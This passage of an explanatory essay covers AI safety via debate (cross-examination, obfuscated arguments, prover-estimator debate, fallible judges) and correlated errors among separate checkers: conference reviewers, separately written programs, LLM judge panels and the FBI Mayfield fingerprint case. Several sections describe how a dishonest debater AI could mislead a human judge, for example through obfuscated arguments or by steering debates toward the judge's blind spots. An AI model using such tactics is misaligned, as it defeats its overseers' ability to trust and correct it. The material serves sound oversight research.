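    - 8 to 11 contains one (true)
    - 12 to 15 contains two (false)
      - 12 to 13 contains one (true)
      - 14 to 15 contains one (false)
        - 14 is not prime (true)
        - 15 is prime (false)

The judge checks a few additions and then notices that 15 is 3 × 5. For the first million numbers, the debaters would need only about 20 splits. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

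Most questions don't divide so neatly. In another of their examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might change sides after every statement, so the debate has to continue until one debater has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

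With perfect play, a debate of reasonable length can settle any question in PSPACE, even though the judge could check only NP proofs without the debaters' help. Whether real debaters behave this way depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim and treat as an empirical question. They also note that a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Their remedy is to use the same AI system for both debaters, which is easier than giving two litigants equally good lawyers.

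The rules differ from a trial's in other ways. Both debaters may defend the same answer, so neither has to argue for a falsehood. And a debater wins by refuting a single point, however many others the opponent made. Without that rule, the judge could not rely on one line of argument from a large tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues worry that people may find the rule unnatural and stay attached to a vivid point after a duller one has been refuted. They also suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can't win just by showing that weak evidence is weak.

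A judge can settle a debate about a long computation by reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one faulty step. If the computation has a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to locate the step Bob chose, then three more bits for its claimed result and two inputs. The total grows by only one bit each time the computation doubles in length. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty step.

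### Questioning a saved copy

Ordinary words are more ambiguous than mathematical terms, and a debater can use that ambiguity to defend a false conclusion. Suppose Alice falsely argues that a new blood-pressure tablet prevented strokes in a trial. She makes two claims: patients on the tablet had fewer strokes than the others, and the researchers chose the patients on the tablet at random. The first claim is true only if "on the tablet" means patients who finished the course, and the second only if it means everyone assigned to the tablet, including those who stopped taking it. Whichever claim Bob attacks, Alice can choose the meaning that makes it true. Because the debate follows only one claim, she never has to defend both claims using the same meaning.

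Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a rule against this, called cross-examination. Each time a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the reply to the judge. Bob asks the saved copy of Alice whether "on the tablet" includes patients who gave up. The copy has no information about which claim the debate went on to examine, so it can't choose the meaning that helps Alice. If it says yes, Bob attacks the claim about strokes, and if it says no, he attacks the claim about random choice. If Alice later contradicts the copy, Bob can show the judge both answers.

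The saved copy of Alice and the present Alice cannot coordinate their answers. With debaters of unlimited ability, the cross-examination rule extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that also lets a debater inspect the internal workings of an earlier copy of its opponent and show the judge any evidence of deception.

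A court cannot copy a witness or reset them to an earlier state, so a lawyer can read out a witness's earlier statement but cannot put new questions to the witness as they were before hearing the rest of the trial. Witnesses can also see where a line of questions is going and prepare for the next question.

Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring, because a debater trained only to win would learn to exaggerate. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time than one who honestly says 98%. Under their scoring, honest estimates score highest on average, and debaters who are confident and wrong are heavily penalized.

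### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Their rules did not solve a problem that Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. In these arguments, a dishonest debater makes a long case that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. An efficient test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a practical amount of time. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some chosen value and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and dividing the ranges further doesn't help. If an argument has a million steps and one hidden error, any step the judge checks will almost always be sound.

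An honest argument can look nearly the same as a dishonest one, because it too may have thousands of steps that all have to be right, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them is wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise the trick in the factoring case, since finding factors is known to be hard. They were more troubled by debates between people about physics problems, where they could build dishonest arguments of this kind for every question they had been studying.

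One strategy for a dishonest debater is to choose a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater asserts the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false, and a debater who doesn't know can't reveal them under questioning.

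This considerably weakens the mathematical case for debate. The results for PSPACE and NEXP assume that the honest debater can find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can compute only for a reasonable time, the judge can trust only answers to questions in a class called MA. This class is roughly NP, except that the verifier may also make random checks. A single prover could settle these questions by writing out a proof, without an opponent.

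One response is to make the debaters write out their whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a reasonable number of steps, even if the dishonest one takes exponentially many. But the argument has to be in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own route to the answer was short.

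### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. At the end, a human judges the last claim.

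Suppose Alice supports a claim with four subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can consistently give each subclaim a 75% chance of being true and still maintain that the main claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says 75% is too low, Alice gains 0.25 in the three cases out of four where it is true and loses 0.75 in the fourth, for an average gain of zero. Alice can gain on average only by knowing something that Bob's estimates miss, so an argument that confuses both debaters no longer helps Alice.

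Bob could abuse this by doubting true claims. But an honest Alice knows the answers and can follow the worst estimate down the tree. Either Bob keeps lying until human judgement exposes the error, or he tells the truth at some level and contradicts an earlier estimate. The rewards grow each round, so Alice gains more by catching Bob late than she lost in earlier rounds.

For this to work, Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in the argument, and the argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated.

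For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Reversing a quarter of the favourable studies would overturn it, so ρ is 4. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 1,000, because a single error, equally likely to be in any step, invalidates it. Alice can lose with such an argument even if she is honest, because Bob only needs to express a little doubt about each step.

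Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments of this kind, and it is safer to reject both. They suggest handling mathematical claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check. But the loss could be large if many important conclusions depend on long chains of reasoning. Even stable arguments require many debates, because the number needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of levels in the tree. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is on the order of a thousand debates.

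The theorem shows that for any fixed strategy of Alice's, a good enough Bob exists who needs only moderately more computing power, but it doesn't provide a Bob that anyone could run in practice. Its construction uses the correct answers at every step, so training would have to find Bob some other way. The bound on Bob's computing power grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined as authors.

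### A judge who is sometimes wrong

All these protocols depend in the end on a person's judgement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained this way: that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies it is mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that it is used where some errors are tolerable. If the judge has predictable blind spots, the second condition fails, because a system can win by exploiting them. Asking the judge again would not help, since the judge would make the same mistake.

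Irving has proposed a partial remedy for a judge who is wrong on a small fraction of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Bob may name a set of up to, say, 1% of all questions and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If Alice can still win, her conclusion doesn't depend on any particular 1% of the judge's answers. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when there is an argument for her conclusion that is robust in this way.

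The set may be too large to write down, so Irving again uses a saved copy, made from Bob before the debate. Whenever a question would go to the judge, the system uses the copy to check whether the question is in the set, then resets the copy so that it cannot adapt its answers. Random samples show whether the copy rejects more questions than it is allowed to. But Bob has to foresee a great deal before the debate begins.

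It is also unclear whether "1% of all questions" refers to the questions people ordinarily face or to those that trained debaters end up putting to the judge, which may be very different. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of ordinary questions, all about an obscure point of statistics. If a dishonest debater learns to steer every argument to that point, the judge will always be wrong. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters reach, but they have to assume the judge's error rate on them, because often nobody knows the correct answers.

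Irving suggests estimating the judge's error rate by giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. If that isn't possible, developers could raise Bob's allowance until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The resulting allowance may be lower than the judge's actual error rate, because it is based on what the system can tolerate.

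## Experiments that give the same case to separate checkers

Researchers can measure how much checkers' mistakes overlap by giving the same case to several checkers who do not confer. They have done this with conference reviewers, programmers and language models.

### Two committees, the same papers

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences instead of in journals, and NeurIPS is one of the largest. In 2014 its programme chairs divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions to both. Neither committee saw the other's reviews. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that 166 papers completed the process. One committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

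The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment, partly to see whether a fivefold growth in submissions had made decisions less consistent. This time the reviewers did not know that any paper had a duplicate. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 882 papers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to two committees | 166 | 882 |
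| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if both committees had drawn lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have if each had accepted papers at random. The growth of the conference made no visible difference, though the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

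Half the accepted papers would change even though the disagreement rate in 2021 was only 23.0%. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, so disagreement over papers near the cut-off can replace much of the list. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who recommended decisions, also marked the ones that could have gone the other way. Counting those as agreements lowers the rate to 16.0%. But the 23.0% already counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and excluding them raises the rate to 26.6%.

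If each paper has a right decision, one of the two committees is wrong whenever they disagree. A 23% disagreement rate therefore means the committees are wrong on at least 11.5% of papers on average. The error rate could be higher, because both committees may be wrong when they agree. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but no good.

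Agreement within a committee is also weaker evidence than it looks. For 24 papers in 2021, one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other was unanimous for rejection. An author who saw only one set of reviews would have had no reason to think the case was close.

The second committee sometimes caught a problem. The 2021 chairs accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had a "fatal flaw". They rejected four papers for fatal flaws even though one committee had been willing to publish them. In two more cases the committees could not agree whether the flaw was fatal, and the chairs eventually accepted both papers.

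Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical problems. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only 3 in common. The reviewers probably disagreed about what counts as a problem, since the organisers describe uncertainty about what to flag as one of the main difficulties of ethics review. Capture-recapture would put the total at about 169, with about 127 missed by both sets, but that estimate assumes that reviewers agreed on what to flag.

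Cortes and Lawrence later used citations to check whether the 2014 reviewers had chosen well. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. But citations measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong. The accepted papers also had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to see.

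They also warn against trying to remove all inconsistency. If every committee made the same mistakes, some kinds of good paper would never be accepted anywhere, whereas inconsistent committees give a rejected paper another chance.

### Programs written separately

Nobody knows the right decision for a conference paper, so the NeurIPS experiments cannot show how often both committees were wrong. Errors in software are easier to identify. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities work separately to write 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it.

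Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But 1,255 inputs made at least two programs fail, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Two of those inputs made eight programs fail.

Having the programmers work separately still helped considerably. In a companion study, Knight and Leveson found that a majority vote among three of the programs failed about 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

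Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues at UCLA, who had developed the method of voting among separately written programs, objected that the experiment used small programs written by students and tested too little. They also said it had not followed their rules for preventing shared mistakes, such as carefully controlling how teams' questions about the specification are answered. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether separately written programs fail independently, and had never claimed that voting was useless.

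The critics had reason to doubt that professional teams' failures would be as strongly correlated, but independence still can't be assumed, because Eckhardt and Lee had already shown that any variation in difficulty between inputs is enough to break it. Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced the faults and found that some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes, in different parts of the program, that happened to cause failures on the same unusual inputs. The three researchers doubted that minor changes, such as having each team use a different programming language, would help much.

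### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models make such comparisons much easier, because one researcher can put thousands of questions to hundreds of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models and about 14,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

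On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Chance is a low standard here because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would probably also match more than 33% of the time. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. Pairs from the same company matched more often than other pairs, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. A developer who replaces every member of a panel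 with a better model may therefore get fewer errors, but those errors may be more strongly correlated across the panel.

The highest figures also suggest it can be hard to tell which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

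Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues tested what would happen if a model graded others against its own answers. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever the judge made the same mistake. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked down correct answers that differed from its own.

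### Nine judges worth about two

Kim and colleagues compared models in pairs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) measured how correlation affects a whole panel of model judges. The panel had nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing the guitar" implies "A man is making music" but leaves open whether he is on a stage.

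Kohli used 1,000 questions from each of three data sets, all with 100 human answers per question, and counted the most common human answer as correct. Two of the data sets, MNLI and SNLI, use the task above. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two explanations fits a short story better. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the effective number of checkers was about 2.2.

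| Data set | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best single judge | Effective number of checkers, nine models | Effective number of checkers, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 | 4.03 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 percentage points. In another test, the judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt, and the panel scored 92.7% while its best member scored 95.5%. More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. On MNLI, weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

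Comparing the panel with the best judge slightly understates the panel's value, because nobody can identify the best judge without a set of correct answers. A judge picked at random from the nine would have scored 67.5% on MNLI on average, 4.5 percentage points below the panel, so using the panel protected against picking a bad judge.

All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering made the results slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.46 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

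The ratio of roughly two to one between people and models is less certain than the low effective number for models. Kohli drew ten answers to each question from the pool of human answers, as if people were interchangeable, rather than following individuals from question to question. Human answers also determined which answers counted as correct, so if the models share a defensible reading of "contradiction" that most people reject, every use of it counts as a shared error. This may matter, because about half of the wrong answers on questions that all nine judges missed were "contradiction".

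### Eight models in place of a conference committee

Reviewing a research paper is very different from answering short questions with fixed answers. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, December 2026) tested up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. It compared the models with the human record at four stages: the first reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the discussion among reviewers and the area chair's decision.

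A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as another person's would, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did best. But eight models together predicted human scores only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

An editor who relied on all eight reviews combined would also have missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that a second human committee would miss some of them too, so these figures don't show that people are more thorough. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) notes that the measure also doesn't count problems that only the models found.

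The later stages of peer review, which are meant to correct the first reviews, did not correct the models' reviews. After the models received the authors' rebuttals, their scores changed together and their shared errors remained. After they received one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores.

In the final stage, nine models acted as area chair. According to Newsroom America, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read model-written reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. In one case, all nine would have accepted a paper the conference had rejected after reading the model-written reviews, but most would have rejected it after reading the human ones.

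Some of that difference would appear even if the model-written reviews were as good as the human ones, because the real area chair had read the human reviews. A model that reads them has the same evidence as the person whose decision it is meant to match. A fairer comparison would give the models reviews from a second human committee. Still, on one paper in nine, all nine models agreed with each other and disagreed with the conference, so a safeguard that flags disagreement among the models would have missed all of those papers.

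Wei, Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more diverse set of models, pointing out weaknesses the reviews had missed, and instructing the models not to conform. None both made the judgements independent and improved the panel's scores. They still consider model reviews useful for raising concerns, but advise against letting a panel of models score papers without a person involved.

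A panel of eight models is thus worth about as much as the three reviews a NeurIPS paper usually receives. But two runs of the same panel would probably agree much more often than two human committees do, because the models would repeat their shared errors. Someone who judged the process by its consistency could mistakenly conclude that it had improved.

*Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar "hivemind effect" in reviews of submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Model reviewers agreed with each other too much about each paper, and their reviews of different papers were too alike.

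### Shared difficulty or shared flaws

Models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard for everyone, including people, or because developers trained the models on similar text by similar methods. Both causes produce the same correlation in errors and limit how much a majority vote helps. A question that is hard for everyone needs better evidence, but a flaw that only models share needs a different kind of checker.

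Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined the two leaderboards used in Kim and colleagues' earlier paper, which Nikhil Garg had also worked on. They borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, and used those estimates to calculate how often two models should be right or wrong together if nothing else connects them. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

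*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), an analysis outside the academic literature, found the same pattern in a different collection of models. Median agreement beyond chance was 0.50, but the median correlation after a similar adjustment was −0.02. When ten models answered 1,500 new questions, a small positive link remained between models from different families.

These results seem to contradict Kohli, who also allowed for difficulty but found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI. The two studies differ mainly in whose answers they used to measure difficulty. Kohli sorted questions into three levels by how much people disagreed about them. Using ten levels raised the explained share to 13.5%. Jo and colleagues inferred difficulty from the models' answers, so a question is difficult if many models get it wrong.

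That second definition can hide the flaw it is meant to reveal. If all the models learned the same false date for a battle, they would all get a question about that date wrong. The method would then label the question difficult and no longer count their shared mistake as evidence that they resemble each other.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 statistical programs of the same type, which predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The programs looked almost unrelated when analysed on their own. When the researchers added programs of other types, which got some of the "difficult" cases right, the correlation among the original 40 became visible. The same happened with OpenAI's models when they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can make any pattern of shared errors look independent.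 They conclude that the data cannot show whether the models on Helm are unrelated or so similar that the method cannot detect their correlation.

Kohli's measure of difficulty, human disagreement, avoids this problem because it comes from outside the models. It is still an imperfect guide, since 100 people can agree about a question that is hard for any system that learned from text. Whether to call that difficulty or a flaw in the models is partly a matter of definition. Someone deciding whether to add a tenth model or a person only needs to know that people often get right what the models all get wrong. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7 independent checkers.

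The analysis by Jo and colleagues is more useful for choosing among models. It shows that two models with high raw agreement may not be unusually similar, because almost any other pair would have failed on the same questions.

Answers to numerical questions show the direction of an error as well as its presence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models for rough estimates, with questions like "How many litres of paint would cover the Eiffel Tower?" The models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, so averaging their answers would cancel less of the error than if some had guessed too high and others too low. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and their errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed that tendency.

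This counts against the idea that difficulty only adds random error. It doesn't prove that training is responsible, because a misleading question could also push people in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič also checked the answer key and found possible mistakes in 5.5% of questions, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

Human reviewers working on the same material would be the best control. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* comes closest, since people and models reviewed the same papers, and the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the people's. The papers' difficulty alone can't easily explain that gap, unless different things make a paper hard for models and for people. But the human scores served as the standard, so a difference in taste between models and people would look like a shared error here too.

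### What mixing model families achieves

The simplest panel is one model that answers several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly the errors in such repeated verdicts correlate on a test of adversarially chosen pairs of answers. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97, so even unlimited repetitions would be worth less than 1.1 independent checkers. For MiniMax's models, it was 0.66 to 0.71, which puts the limit at about 1.5.

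Fortuna and Bertalanič got a similar result with estimates. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been equally scattered but centred on the true value, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

Mixing different models works better than repeating one, but usually not by much. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% lower error than teams that repeated one of those models. None of the 4,928 mixtures they examined was significantly better than the best single-model team. Their models were small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also found that panels of models from different families performed worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent.

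In Kohli's panel, judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel of only the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective number of 1.9, compared with 2.2 for the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions.

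Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two checkers both accept a false claim, the case that matters most for a second opinion. They tested 15 models from five families, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but they accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time compared with 9.8%). With a second type of classifier, they did so slightly more often than same-family pairs (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

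Simple arithmetic explains why the effect is small. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share only to 8.2%. Replacing one of the checkers with a less accurate model from another family could easily cancel that gain. Across all pairs in the experiment, the share of false claims that both checkers accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from the same company.

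Giving checkers different methods may produce larger differences between them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared six automated reviewing systems on astrophysics papers with planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers put in on purpose. The systems differed in their instructions and in how they organised the work, and some combined models from three companies. Correlations between the errors they detected ranged from 0.20 to 0.54.

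Two of the systems had a correlation of 0.27 overall, but only about 0.04 on wrong citations and wrong numbers. Each was the best of the six at detecting one of those two kinds of error. Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts this benefit when different methods have difficulty with different things. The result comes from one field and from errors that researchers inserted, which may be easier to divide between specialised checkers than the mistakes scientists make themselves. It gives a developer with a limited budget some reason to build one checker for citations and another for calculations, instead of adding another general-purpose model to review the whole paper.

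## Checkers who know each other's verdict

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it abroad for help. An FBI examiner searched databases covering more than 47 million people, and one database returned 20 similar prints. The examiner mistakenly decided that the fourth on the list, which belonged to an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, was a match. A second examiner verified the match, a unit chief agreed with it, and a court-appointed expert later confirmed it.

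The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reconstructs how this happened. The first examiner, Terry Green, found as many as ten points where the ridges of the two prints ended or split in the same arrangement, which is very rare for different people's fingers. Green then began to see further points in the murky Madrid print because they were in Mayfield's clear print. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match at all, which Green explained as a separate touch, perhaps by another person.

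FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. The unit chief, Michael Wieners, had already looked at Green's screen and said the comparison looked good. He assigned the verification to John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, who knew that a colleague had declared a match. Massey verified the match, and Wieners then accepted it without doing a complete examination himself, although the upper left part of the print had given him "heartburn from the get-go". He later admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him.

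Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult for the time available, and the other may have mentioned doubts in passing. Neither gave a formal verdict, so the laboratory had no disagreement to resolve.

On 13 April, Spanish police reported that the prints did not match. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed, the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. FBI agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the court's expert, Kenneth Moses, testified that the print was Mayfield's, and on the same day Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went home the next day, after two weeks in custody.

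The later examiners may simply have repeated the first one's verdict. Wieners more or less said that he did, but the evidence about Massey is unclear. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, and colleagues thought he would not have deferred to Green. The Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that the verification procedure had biased him, partly because Moses made the same mistake without working for the FBI. Moses's mistake is evidence against pressure from colleagues, but not against the influence of a known verdict, because the court had appointed him to review the FBI's identification. The resemblance between the prints could also have misled examiners working independently.

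The laboratory's general record is more worrying. Examiners said that verifiers hardly ever declined to confirm a match. Wieners had not had to settle a single dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Because the verifiers knew the first verdict, nobody could tell whether this record came from very careful first examiners or from verifiers who always agreed.

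### Blind verification

A blind verifier examines the evidence without knowing what the first examiner decided. But if the laboratory sends only matches for verification, the verifier can guess the verdict. A team reviewing the FBI's procedures therefore proposed adding decoy prints and using difficult cases that contain no match for up to 10% of the blind packages.

The Office of the Inspector General supported the idea but objected to the team's plan for one blind verification per case, because the verifier would have been able to tell which one it was. The office preferred to scatter non-matching pairs among all verifications, with someone other than the first examiner choosing them. A verifier who approved everything would then approve the non-matching pairs too, and the laboratory would notice. But the pairs have to be hard to tell apart, and one consultant warned that such pairs are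 difficult to find.

The office also recommended that examiners record what they see in a crime-scene print before they study the suspect's print closely, so that they don't read details from the second print into the first. If a verifier declines to confirm a match, it recommended that the laboratory consider starting again with new examiners, because the verifier may be "talked into" agreeing if the first examiner and the verifier have to reach agreement.

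The FBI also re-examined 16 earlier identifications, using examiners who did not know the original conclusions. They reached the same conclusion in all 16. That is reassuring but weak evidence, since a laboratory that was wrong 17% of the time would still get 16 right in a row about one time in twenty. The FBI had chosen only cases that relied on digital images, and image quality did not cause the Mayfield error.

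### The same prints with a different story

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested whether outside information can change an expert's reading of a fingerprint. The researchers recruited five examiners, with 17 years' experience on average, who had agreed to be tested at some unannounced time in the next year. For each examiner, they took from the archives a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague then showed the examiner this pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background story.

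Only one examiner again called the prints a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, had confirmed that all five pairs were matches.

The experiment had no comparison group that judged its old prints again without a story. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves even without one, about 10% of the time in research cited by Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013). At that rate, at least four of five examiners would change their minds by chance in about one of every 2,200 such experiments. The prints in this experiment may have been harder than usual, but they would have to be much harder to explain the result.

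Five people are too few to estimate the size of the effect in ordinary work, and being told that a match is a famous mistake is a much stronger influence than knowing that a colleague approved it. The story also pushed examiners towards rejecting a match, whereas the Mayfield verifiers knew of a verdict in favour of one. In earlier experiments with students, Dror and colleagues found that emotional background information had little effect on judgements of clear pairs of prints but did affect judgements of ambiguous ones. Knowing the first verdict would therefore probably do verifiers' work most harm in difficult cases, where a second opinion is most valuable.

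### When people hear each other's answers

The same problem arises when people estimate quantities. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland and let them revise each estimate several times. Only some students saw other participants' estimates between rounds. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their combined estimate did not become more accurate.

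For example, suppose a road is 120 km long and three people estimate 60, 100 and 140 km. After hearing one another, they revise their estimates to 90, 100 and 110. The average is 100 both times, so the group's answer is no more accurate. But the average individual error has fallen from 33 km to 20, and two of the three people are closer to the truth, so they can truthfully say that listening helped. Someone who sees only the final estimates will also think the group knows the length quite precisely, although the true length is now outside their range.

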